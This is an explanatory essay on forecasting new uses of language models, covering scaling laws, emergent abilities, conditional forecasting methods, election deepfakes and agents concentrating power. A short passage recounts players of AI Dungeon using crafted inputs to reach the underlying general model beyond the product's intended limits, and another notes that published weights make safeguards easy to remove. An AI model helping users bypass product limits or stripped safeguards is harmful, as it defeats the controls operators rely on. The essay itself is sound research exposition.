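# New uses of capable language models and how to anticipate them

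## What counts as a new use of a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. Software uses the model to write by picking a likely piece, adding it to the text and running the model again. Chatbots, coding assistants and automated research tools all work this way. By the start of 2026, almost a billion people used general-purpose AI systems in their daily lives, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

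Developers build language models without first deciding everything people will use them for. Programs that complete sentences turned out to be able to translate, tutor, write software and draft fraudulent emails. Later models can take on whole projects or read every page of a large archive. Some future uses may do a great deal of good, and a few could be catastrophic, for instance if a small group got the help it lacked to build a biological weapon from a model. Anticipating a new use means describing it and judging how likely it is before anyone uses a model that way.

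### How language models improve

A language model is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The numbers start out random. In training, an algorithm runs text through the function and adjusts the numbers slightly so that the piece of text that actually came next gets a higher probability. Developers don't enter individual facts by hand, such as that apples grow on trees. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a new model's abilities as "discovered, not designed". Developers find out what a model can do by testing it once it exists.

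Researchers measure progress in training by prediction error, which they call loss or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The error for that word is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, and the loss is the average error over every piece of the text. A probability of 50% gives an error of about 0.7, 5% gives about 3, and 100% gives 0.

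Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, in a stage called pre-training that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they train the model further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as the right answer to a mathematics problem. They have also trained models to write out intermediate steps before answering, so that more computing time produces a better answer. Raschka describes pre-training as supplying knowledge, post-training as giving the model access to it, and the software around the model as letting the model apply it.

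How much each training stage matters depends partly on the years considered. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the other methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from pre-training, in which a predictor is trained on a very large corpus. His counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning altogether. That omission can be large, as Lorica (2026) shows in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* by comparing two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 respectively. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from OpenAI's figures that almost all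 of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the move to models that reason in steps, gains that pre-training loss would not have shown.

Scale improves models in a more regular way. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's prediction error, or loss, to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. In the simplest form, L = a × C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is computing power, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to models they have already trained. Each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the loss by the same factor; if b were 0.05, that factor would be about 0.89. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) compare model size, data and length of training to the ingredients of a chemical reaction in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. All three have to grow together, or a shortage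 of one limits the gain. The loss also has a floor, because some of what comes next in a text is impossible to predict.

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a memory file or a command line, and run in a loop so that it can carry out a task with many steps. The model proposes an action, the surrounding software executes it and returns the result as new text, and the model proposes the next action, until the task is done or the agent reaches its resource limit.

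In December 2026, the strongest models, working as agents, often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have settled famous open problems in mathematics, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. These abilities are recent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, still described agents that simple errors could derail partway through a long project.

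### Capability and use

A capability is something a model can do when someone sets it up properly and asks, whether or not anyone does so in practice. A use is something people do with a capability, or could do to get something they want, such as money, knowledge or harm to somebody else.

Ganguli and colleagues gave language models of increasing size short descriptions of defendants from a dataset of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each person would reoffend. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, an algorithm built for this purpose. The model was also biased. When the description included the defendant's race, its rate of false predictions of reoffending was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

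Developers were not typically deploying language models for this task, and the experimenters thought nobody should. The models could still do it, about as poorly as the purpose-built algorithm, and this capability had grown along with the models while people were focused on other things. To turn it into a use, somebody would have had to want it, package it, and get judges and lawyers to accept it, and none of those steps depends on the models.

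The difference between capability and use also misleads people who start from test scores. Researchers usually measure capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do well in controlled tests but worse in real conditions, where interfaces are unfamiliar and problems take unusual forms. A high score on a medical exam is therefore weak evidence that hospitals will use the model, and a forecast of use needs a separate argument about who would use it and why.

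### Three ways a use becomes possible

The most familiar source of new uses is a new ability, and the improvement behind it can be small. In January 2026 the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic had improved only incrementally, yet had crossed an "invisible capability line" beyond which they could solve much harder coding problems. Willison (2026) was reporting an impression rather than a measurement, but arithmetic makes such a line plausible. If a job has 20 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about 36% of such jobs, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 82%. Many people would hand over work to the second agent, but few would to the first.

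A new use can also appear when a model's price falls but its abilities stay the same. A historian who reads 40 pages an hour would need 25,000 hours, or more than twelve working years, to read an archive of a million pages, so nobody reads all of it. A model that can summarise one page can summarise all of them, but at ten cents a page this would cost $100,000, which few archives would pay. At a tenth of a cent a page it would cost $1,000, which a doctoral student might be able to afford. (These prices are only illustrative.) The same calculation applies to a secret police force with a million intercepted letters.

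Finally, access can spread through products built around a model, which by itself is of little use to most people. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines GPT-5 and other models with a chat window, web access and filters. Other companies can rent a model and build their own products on it. Products sometimes give users more access to the model than their makers intend. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. Players found that with the right inputs they could use the game to reach the general model and discuss any topic.

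Publishing a model's weights spreads access furthest. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without the developer seeing how they use it, and can remove its safeguards more easily than if it were behind a company's interface. Nobody can recall the model afterwards. Developers can also reproduce some of a closed model's ability by training a smaller model on its outputs, a method called distillation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. The risk of catastrophic harm may depend more on who has access to a dangerous ability than on how advanced the best models are, since the ability is a much smaller problem when only a few monitored customers can use it than when anyone can download it for free.

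One kind of case is hard to classify under these routes. Some time after developers had trained their models, researchers noticed that asking a model to "think step by step" made it much better at mathematics, with no further training. By the definition above, the models already had this capability, though it looked new to users as knowledge of how to draw it out spread.

### Predictable error and surprising abilities

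In February 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic gave the classic account of why uses are hard to foresee. They described what they called a paradox. A company could predict fairly precisely how much a given budget would lower a model's loss, and models with lower loss performed better on average across many tasks. This made large models a safer investment, so companies built them, but nobody could predict which particular tasks the next model would be able to do.

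The best-known example in "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" is three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of such sums right. At 13 billion parameters the figure was 8%, and at 175 billion it was 80%. Gopher, a model from DeepMind, showed a similar jump on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%. Every version below 6 billion parameters stayed under 30%, and the full model, with 280 billion, reached 60%. The paper compares this to weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than on average over a season. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the average barely moves.

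Other researchers have since disputed how sudden these jumps were, because a score that gives partial credit for each correct digit rises smoothly. Their objection doesn't address the paper's other source of surprise, which is that a language model accepts any input on any subject, and some of its abilities stay unknown until somebody asks for them. In the reoffending experiment, for example, accuracy rose with model size, but somebody had to think of testing it. CSET likewise observes that people can't predict a capability they haven't thought to measure.

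Loss, the predictable half of the paradox, has become less regular. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a set of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord has worried that the change in slope is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports this concern, doubts it, but notes that OpenAI itself admits the test set is small.

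Even if the bend is real, it does not refute scaling laws, because OpenAI plotted its models by date and a scaling law relates loss to what goes into training. Raschka would like to see the same chart with computing power on the horizontal axis. The bend does undermine the habit of predicting dates from a smooth curve. A forecaster with the right formula must still guess how fast developers will increase the inputs and improve their methods. Even a correct forecast of loss would not have shown which abilities came with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, said of the chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level.

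### Why surprise matters for catastrophic risk

With most new technology, people see how others use it and then adjust. Schools responded to essay-writing chatbots this way, and the harm from the delay was tolerable. This approach fails when the first serious instance of a use could kill very large numbers of people, because safeguards, laws and defences take time to build and would have to be in place beforehand.

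Even finding out whether a danger exists is slow. CSET recounts an experiment by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which teams spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks, some with a language model and some without. The models available at the time did not seem to help. But designing and running such trials took until almost a year after GPT-4's release, and by then developers were working on stronger models. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could no longer rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this position an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in measures that do not work and waiting for proof may leave a society exposed.

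Anticipating a new use can give people some of the time they need to prepare, if the prediction is specific enough to act on. Security specialists use a threat model, which describes who could cause a harm, the steps they would take, and what they would need for each step. For a biological attack, the steps include making a plan, obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work. A model that drafts excellent plans removes one obstacle but may not remove the others, and experts say it is hard to assess how effective the material obstacles still are. Laying out the steps shows which capability to test for and where a defence, such as screening orders for genetic material, would still help once models have that capability.

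No standard procedure exists for anticipating new uses of language models, and people who attempt it borrow from machine learning, security economics, forecasting research and the ethics of technology. A workable procedure starts by specifying which uses to forecast, by what date, and under what conditions. The forecaster then estimates what coming models will be able to do, partly from measured trends such as the length of task that agents can complete, and searches existing models for abilities that nobody has noticed. Next, the forecaster works out which uses those capabilities could lead to as costs fall and obstacles disappear, and ranks them by likelihood. Past predictions provide a check, and those about mass persuasion and the automation of whole projects are now old enough to compare with events. Finally, the forecaster decides which first signs to watch for and what someone should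 do on seeing them.

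## Setting the question: how far ahead and under what conditions

Suppose someone asks whether judges will use language models to write most of their rulings in 2032. The answer depends on what models can do by then, the law, what judges and the public will accept, and how many cases the courts must handle. If all of these can change at once, almost any answer is defensible. An analyst therefore has to choose which conditions to hold fixed and which to vary before making a forecast.

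Anticipatory ethics is the attempt to identify the moral problems of a new technology early enough to influence how people build it. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2025) proposes varying the technology while holding society roughly constant. His method also suits forecasts of how people will use language models.

### Holding society still

In Lazar's approach, the analyst assumes a plausible extension of existing systems and keeps the laws, markets, political alignments and habits around them roughly as they are today. The analyst then identifies features of the technology that, under those conditions, make a particular harm or benefit more likely without guaranteeing it. Researchers who study technology call such features affordances. Lazar does not attempt all-things-considered predictions, meaning statements about how the world will go once every influence has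 had its effect.

In April 2025, Lazar considered three futures for AI agents, his running example. Agents might stall because impressive demonstrations never became reliable products, learn to do more or less anything a competent person can do with a computer, or surpass people at everything. An analyst can work out what each future would lead to without first deciding which is most likely.

Both restrictions keep the speculation under control. If society could vary too, the analyst would have to invent a whole world as well as the machine. If the machine were purely hypothetical, the analyst could rule out almost no story, and nobody could do anything about the machine today except stop the research. Lazar uses the term "technological horizon" for the range of possible worlds we can reasonably understand, given present technology and institutions. This horizon moves as systems improve and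 isn't a fixed number of years. In his later slides, *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, he describes agents that can already do a significant share of computer-based work, so the future in which they stall early no longer needs much attention.

Lazar thinks anticipation is especially worthwhile when four conditions hold: progress is rapid, discoveries may soon be used across society, the outcomes could be very good or very bad, and people have some way to influence them beforehand. The second condition is the most doubtful for AI, because many technologies have spread slowly. Lazar replies that the companies building or financing the best models also control much of the software everyone else relies on, so a new model can reach billions of people through a routine update. But an update only gives people access to a capability, and they may still take years to find a use for it.

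Lazar compares AI with human cloning in terms of how much people can influence each. An ethicist can advise on whether cloning should go ahead but can't adjust the process to serve human values, whereas developers can adjust how an AI agent behaves. They can also build products for good purposes that nobody has thought of yet. Lazar complains that academic reviewers readily accept speculation about a technology's harms but are much less comfortable with proposals for new uses.

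### How early to ask

The difficulty of choosing a date goes back to what is now called Collingridge's dilemma, which the British technology scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can control it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the early ignorance to the technology itself, which is still changing and shows its effects only once people deploy it widely.

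Publishing a model's weights is an extreme case because the developer can cancel the release until the last day, perhaps with little evidence of danger, but can't undo it afterwards, even if stronger evidence emerges.

*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) proposes early prediction as a way out of Collingridge's dilemma. Researchers would try to work out which futures would follow if governments left a technology alone, and which would follow from particular rules. Collingridge put more weight on being able to change course. As Genus and Stirling explain, he wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer many small installations to a few enormous ones, so that mistakes would be easier to correct. This is probably the better advice for most new uses of language models, but it doesn't help with catastrophic harms, so forecasting should prioritize those.

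The dilemma also suggests that a forecast must look further ahead than the time it takes to build a defence. If a new screening system for orders of genetic material needed two years, a warning six months ahead would come too late. A forecast for thirty years ahead would leave plenty of time, but the analyst could no longer assume that today's companies and laws would still exist.

### Whether the horizon includes transformative AI

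Lazar's method would be of limited use for catastrophic risk if the horizon stopped just short of the most dangerous systems. He defines transformative AI as AI that rapidly and radically changes nearly every sector of society, with unprecedented capabilities that are hard to anticipate in detail. Such AI seems to lie beyond the horizon, where Lazar agrees that anticipation is usually a bad strategy.

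He nevertheless suspects that transformative AI lies within it. He thinks it has a real chance of arriving within a decade. If it does, it will probably resemble current systems about as closely as DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, resembles the much older GPT-2. Society's large structures will probably still be recognisable. The developers will most likely be the companies that lead the field now, so people can already try to influence them.

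The comparison with GPT-2 also weakens Lazar's argument. R1 has a similar architecture, but nobody studying GPT-2 in 2019 could have predicted which mathematics problems R1 would solve. Knowing how a system works narrows the possibilities less than he needs, for the same reasons that GPT-3's arithmetic was a surprise.

His assumption about society has weakened too. In the essay he called the world's social structures "comparatively stable", at least on the largest scale, but the later slides start from "institutional decline" and describe liberal democracies sliding into crises that reinforce one another. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people respond to what they expect AI to do, by organising, resisting or demanding new laws, and that these responses may change society before the expected technology arrives. A widely believed forecast could therefore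 change the social conditions it was based on.

Neither point makes it wrong to hold institutions fixed, provided the analyst states this as an assumption. Someone else can then redo the forecast with a new licensing law or a weaker court system. For transformative AI, Lazar himself thinks varying only the technology may be the riskier choice, since it would affect everything. He recommends starting from present society and tracing how one change would lead to the next, which he considers better justified than imagining life ten years after the technology arrives.

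### When the "if" disappears

The best-known attack on this sort of reasoning, Nordmann's *If and Then* (2007), predates modern language models and concerns nanotechnology and human enhancement. Nordmann criticised arguments that start with a merely possible technology and end with a consequence that needs attention now, as though the possibility had become a fact. For example, if we could conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Nordmann objected to turning this into the claim that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder.

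He found a less obvious version in the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. The devices had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 about four years later. At a similar rate of progress, according to the minutes, they might match natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that selecting letters through effort differed from transmitting thoughts, so progress in the first was not a trend that could be extended to the second. He preferred the way people had handled global warming, first checking that the trend was real and then looking for ways to slow it.

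Nordmann is right about the logic, but it is hard to say in advance which futures are too incredible to study. He criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom for arguing that people should consider the possibility of human-level AI within 50 years because nobody could rule it out. Nordmann thought this put the burden of proof on the wrong side. In 2025 Lazar pointed out that even Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, expected human-level AI within two decades. Anyone who put the subject aside in 2007 would have lost valuable time.

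In a reply to Nordmann, Grunwald argues that speculation has a place in thinking about future technology if people make clear what sort of knowledge it rests on, but that they shouldn't present it as applied ethics.

A related charge is technological determinism, the belief that a technology's properties settle what it will do to society. Lazar thinks much writing on AI and human extinction is deterministic in this way. He avoids this by looking for hazards and for points where people could intervene. He cites biased algorithms as a success, because researchers exposed the bias early, companies corrected some of the systems, and the harm was smaller than the research might have led people to fear. It's difficult to know how much the warnings helped, since nobody can observe what would have happened without them. But the example shows why a prediction of harm that doesn't come true may still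 have been a good one.

Critics also say that forecasts of powerful AI feed the industry's hype and distract from the harm it does now. Lazar answers that a conditional forecast can't plausibly add to hype. That seems too hasty, since the newspapers and scholars in Nordmann's examples easily lost track of the condition. The two philosophers also disagree about distraction. Nordmann calls ethical concern a scarce resource, while Lazar says it is an empirical question whether attention to one problem reduces attention to another, but neither of them measures this. Even if attention is scarce, a small chance of a very large disaster can deserve some of it.

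### The election that synthetic media did not decide

The fears about AI before the 2024 elections are an example of forecasting from the technology alone. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians (realistic AI-made video, images or audio) to "an atomic bomb" that could change how people vote, as Tech Policy Press reports in *The AI Election Panic*. Six weeks before the US election, more than half of Americans were extremely or very concerned that AI would spread misleading information, according to Brookings's *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*.

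The forecasters were right about the technology. In January 2024, up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters received a call that used a copy of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting. PolitiFact reports in *Not the AI election* that a street magician said he had made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. Yet the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results.

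*Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) explains that the predictions left out several steps between making a fake and affecting an election. Voters have to see the fake among everything else competing for their attention, and they have to believe it. It must then change whether or how they vote, and even ordinary campaign advertising rarely does that. AI made fakes easier to make, but people could already invent a story or put a false caption on an old photograph. Most voters also rely on a few sources they trust, and a more realistic video doesn't make them trust a source they don't know.

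In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) checked this against a database of known cases from around the world. In 39 of the 78 cases, nobody was trying to deceive anyone. For each of the other 39, they estimated that similar content would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make without AI. They acknowledge that the database may have missed many fakes, so this is better evidence about the cases that attracted attention than about election deepfakes in general.

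Laws and reputations also mattered. The consultant behind the New Hampshire call faced a $6 million fine. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that political consultants and other creators often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote a candidate, to limit their legal and reputational risks.

Such restraints can weaken quickly. Spending to promote AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterms was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle, according to Deck (2026) in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads, although both parties could buy the same tools. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the effect on voters seems to have stayed small, but Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI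 and Elections*, still consider the technology's effectiveness an open question. A forecast made after 2024 that assumed campaigns would stay cautious would have badly underestimated the use of these ads, though it might have been right about their effect.

### Three questions about agents and power

Lazar applies his method to the worry that AI agents will concentrate power. Agents extend what their owners can do without supervision, and a few large platforms already have considerable power over their users. He therefore expects strong pressure towards centralisation, though he doesn't conclude that centralisation will happen.

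The question "Will AI agents concentrate power?" is too vague to forecast. It has no date, and two people could watch the same events and give opposite answers. It also doesn't distinguish between power over a market, over customers and over citizens. A usable conditional question specifies a condition that someone can check, what stays fixed, an outcome that people who disagree would judge the same way, and a date.

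Take as the shared condition that by 31 December 2027 at least one agent on public sale can complete, 80% of the time, a set of office tasks that each take a skilled person a week. The forecasters choose the tasks in advance. The vague question could then become these three:

1. If that condition holds, and US and EU competition law stays as it was at the end of 2026, will the three largest sellers of AI agents to businesses take more than 80% of worldwide revenue from such sales in 2028? A market survey chosen in advance settles the answer by 30 June 2029.
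2. If that condition holds, and US law still lets online shops turn away other companies' agents, will at least three of the five largest US online shops do so on 31 December 2028? Their published terms and a test purchase settle the answer.
3. If that condition holds, and courts in the G20 countries keep their present powers, will the government of any of those countries have a published rule by 31 December 2029 that lets an agent order a person's detention without an official approving the case?

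The thresholds are illustrative, and the market question needs a baseline before anyone uses it. If three companies already took 85% of the revenue in 2026, the answer could be "yes" even if power had become less concentrated. The question about shops comes closest to Lazar's concern, because customers who can't bring their own agent have to rely on one the shop controls.

The question about detention matters most for catastrophic risk. A ruler who needs thousands of officials to arrest opponents depends on their cooperation, and some may refuse. Agents could remove that check. The answer to this question is also the least informative. A "yes" would be alarming, but a "no" would provide little reassurance because a government could let agents make detention decisions in secret.

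A forecaster answering any of the three should give one probability for the condition and another for the outcome if the condition is met. Suppose there is a 70% chance that agents reach the required level, and a 50% chance that the shops turn away outside agents if they do. The chance of both is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. Reporting the 50% on its own as the chance of exclusion would be the mistake Nordmann described.

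The forecaster should also ask what happens if the condition fails. If the shops would then turn away outside agents with a probability of 40%, the total chance of exclusion is 35% + 0.3 × 40%, or 47%, and most of that chance would remain even without the more capable agents. The agents may not be the cause of the difference between 50% and 40%, because a world in which they improve quickly may also have more investment and more anxious shopkeepers, and either could change the shops' policies.

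## Predicting capabilities that appear suddenly

A forecast such as "if agents can do a week of office work by 2027, online shops will turn them away" needs a probability for its first half. The forecaster can extend the trend if scores on a task have risen steadily. But when every model so far has scored zero, there is no trend to extend, and the ability could appear in the next model or many years from now.

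### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. They called these abilities emergent, meaning that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted them. One example was GPT-3's ability to add three-digit numbers. Another was the ability to answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Models with about 10 billion parameters scored at about chance on it, while those with 70 to 280 billion scored clearly higher.

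One case shows the risk of explaining a model's failure too quickly. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at full size, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance with about three times as many parameters and no significant change of architecture. Prompting techniques could also start working suddenly. Asking for intermediate steps helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters, so a developer who tried it on a small model could reasonably have dropped it.

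*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that apparent jumps in capability can come from how tests are scored rather than from a sudden change in the model. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and many tests give credit only if every token of the answer is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, an answer of n tokens is right with probability pⁿ. For an answer of 10 tokens, raising p from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the score from about 11% to about 60%.

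| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all 10 are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

The biggest improvement per token in the table, from 50% to 80%, hardly shows in the middle column. A model with a 0.1% success rate would score zero on a 100-question test about 91% of the time.

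Sudden jumps in capability are connected to scaling laws through the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability p that a model gives the correct token. So p = e^(−loss), and the chance of getting all n tokens of an answer right is e^(−n × loss). As models grow and the loss falls smoothly, this chance stays close to zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation on four models of the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored each answer by how many tokens had to change to correct it, the jump became a gradual improvement. When they added test questions, even the small models scored above chance on the all-or-nothing measure. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under only two scoring rules, exact match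 and right-or-wrong multiple choice. BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, so if the models had changed suddenly, the other scores should have jumped as well.

They even created a jump deliberately through their choice of measure. They trained image-compression networks whose average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger, then counted only the images that a network reproduced to within a chosen error. By that measure, the larger networks suddenly acquired an ability.

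The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is untrue. If a model has learned the method for some sums but not others, its mistakes cluster, and it gets more answers completely right than pⁿ predicts. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities were artefacts of measurement, not that language models can't have such abilities.

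### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of their 12 benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and school mathematics problems in each language), models scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, regardless of size.

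For the two exams, they then replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the probability a model gave to the correct option, and the threshold remained. They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities for all the options, so lower is better. This score did improve before the threshold. But a model that knows nothing and gives each of four options 25% gets 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and the models whose loss was still above the threshold did no better than that. Those models could have improved just by becoming less confident in wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to smooth away jumps in the performance of LaMDA, another Google model. A smooth curve like this is convincing only if it includes a comparison with guessing.

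The scoring rule therefore explains many of the jumps, but probably not all. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, come to a similar view and cite an earlier study in which as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers have also seen sharp transitions in individual examples and inside networks during training, but they don't yet know which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in mechanism.

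A jump that comes from the scoring rule can still matter to someone forecasting uses. A phone number with nine correct digits out of ten reaches the wrong person. A translation with one wrong word in twenty may save a translator time, but a program with one wrong symbol in twenty probably won't run. The same steady improvement in skill can make one use possible years before another. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that people often care about the all-or-nothing result, and that researchers may find the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump.

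Even when a forecaster chooses a smooth measure in advance, small errors in the forecast grow when the forecaster converts it into a rate of complete successes. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens and the forecaster expects the next model to get each one right 99% of the time. The predicted chance of a fully correct answer is then 37%. If the model actually gets each token right 99.5% of the time, the chance is 61%.

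### The objection to the word "emergence"

Some scientists who study complex systems think that machine learning researchers misuse the term "emergence". Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, explain that a system has emergent properties when a simpler description of it still predicts its behaviour. For example, engineers can use pressure and volume to predict how water flows, without tracking its molecules. Emergent properties don't have to appear suddenly. A computer program may start working only when the programmer adds the last loop, but that sudden success doesn't make it emergent.

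Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, at least some of which should hold before a capability is called emergent: a new organisation that comes from adding components, a rapid change of phase, compressed internal representations, a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities, and the use of what was learned on one task to solve others. All five concern what happens inside the network, so a leap in test scores is not enough to show emergence. A possible example is a model that learned only from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and seems to have formed an internal picture of the board. But Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence incomplete, because another study found something closer to a large collection of rules of thumb.

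Much of this dispute is about vocabulary, since an ability is equally dangerous whether or not it meets a physicist's definition of emergence. But the term is ambiguous, because researchers use "emergent" both for abilities that arrived suddenly and for abilities that nobody had trained for or expected. Krakauer and colleagues are also right that test scores alone can't show whether a network has reorganised itself, and some forecasters have started to examine networks' internal workings.

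### Forecasting from fine-tuned models

The most developed method for predicting a jump relies on fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on examples of one task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that a model too weak to beat chance with a few examples in its prompt can do so after fine-tuning. The more examples they used for fine-tuning, the weaker the model that could make the jump. They reasoned that one could measure this shift in weak models and use it to estimate when a model would succeed without fine-tuning.

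They started with checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training, from OpenLLaMA, a family of models with public weights. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on different amounts of data and described its score with a bent line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the checkpoint's pre-training loss, B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which the score begins to rise, and A is how steeply it rises after that. The bend moves with the number of fine-tuning examples, D, according to a second formula:

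E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

They fitted the constants k, α and C together with A and B. They then set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave the loss at which a model should succeed without fine-tuning, and calculated a range of plausible values around that loss.

For the main test, they fitted the formulas only to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored at or near the level of guessing on four benchmarks. They then compared the predictions with the results of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, whose scores had jumped on all four. Each prediction fell within 0.1 of the true loss. To find out how early the method worked, they removed the more advanced checkpoints step by step. The method could still predict the jump on MMLU from models trained with 4.3 times less computing power than the first model to succeed. The factor was 3.9 for school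 mathematics, 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical, and only 1.9 for common-sense questions.

If a developer quadrupled its computing power every year, the best of these results would give it about a year's warning. The tolerance of 0.1 is also less strict than it sounds, because a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. The largest LLaMA 2, an older Meta model with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of APPS, a set of hard programming problems. Snell and colleagues predicted that the jump would come at a loss about 0.15 lower, which they converted to roughly 325 billion parameters (with a range from 250 to 500 billion), more than four times as many. They had no larger LLaMA 2 to check the forecast against.

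Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change that more pre-training would have brought, or it may bring out something the model could already do. In the second case, the method overlaps with the search for hidden capabilities in existing models. They also doubt that the method will work as well for agents, which have to combine many skills. The formulas measure progress by pre-training loss, so they could miss a jump that comes from reinforcement learning.

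Forecasts based on small models can also be wrong because the models were poorly tuned. Lourie and colleagues trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and varied the training settings, such as how much each step adjusts the weights. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings for each model size, they saw no scaling law. With 256 combinations they found an accurate one, but small errors still built up when they extrapolated to larger models. A forecaster who finds no trend in a few experiments with small models may have tried too few settings.

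### The same model, trained again

Training depends partly on chance, because a model starts from random numbers and usually sees its text in a random order. Developers normally train a large model only once, so each point on a chart of scores against size comes from a single run. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* how different the chart would look if the developers had started from other random numbers.

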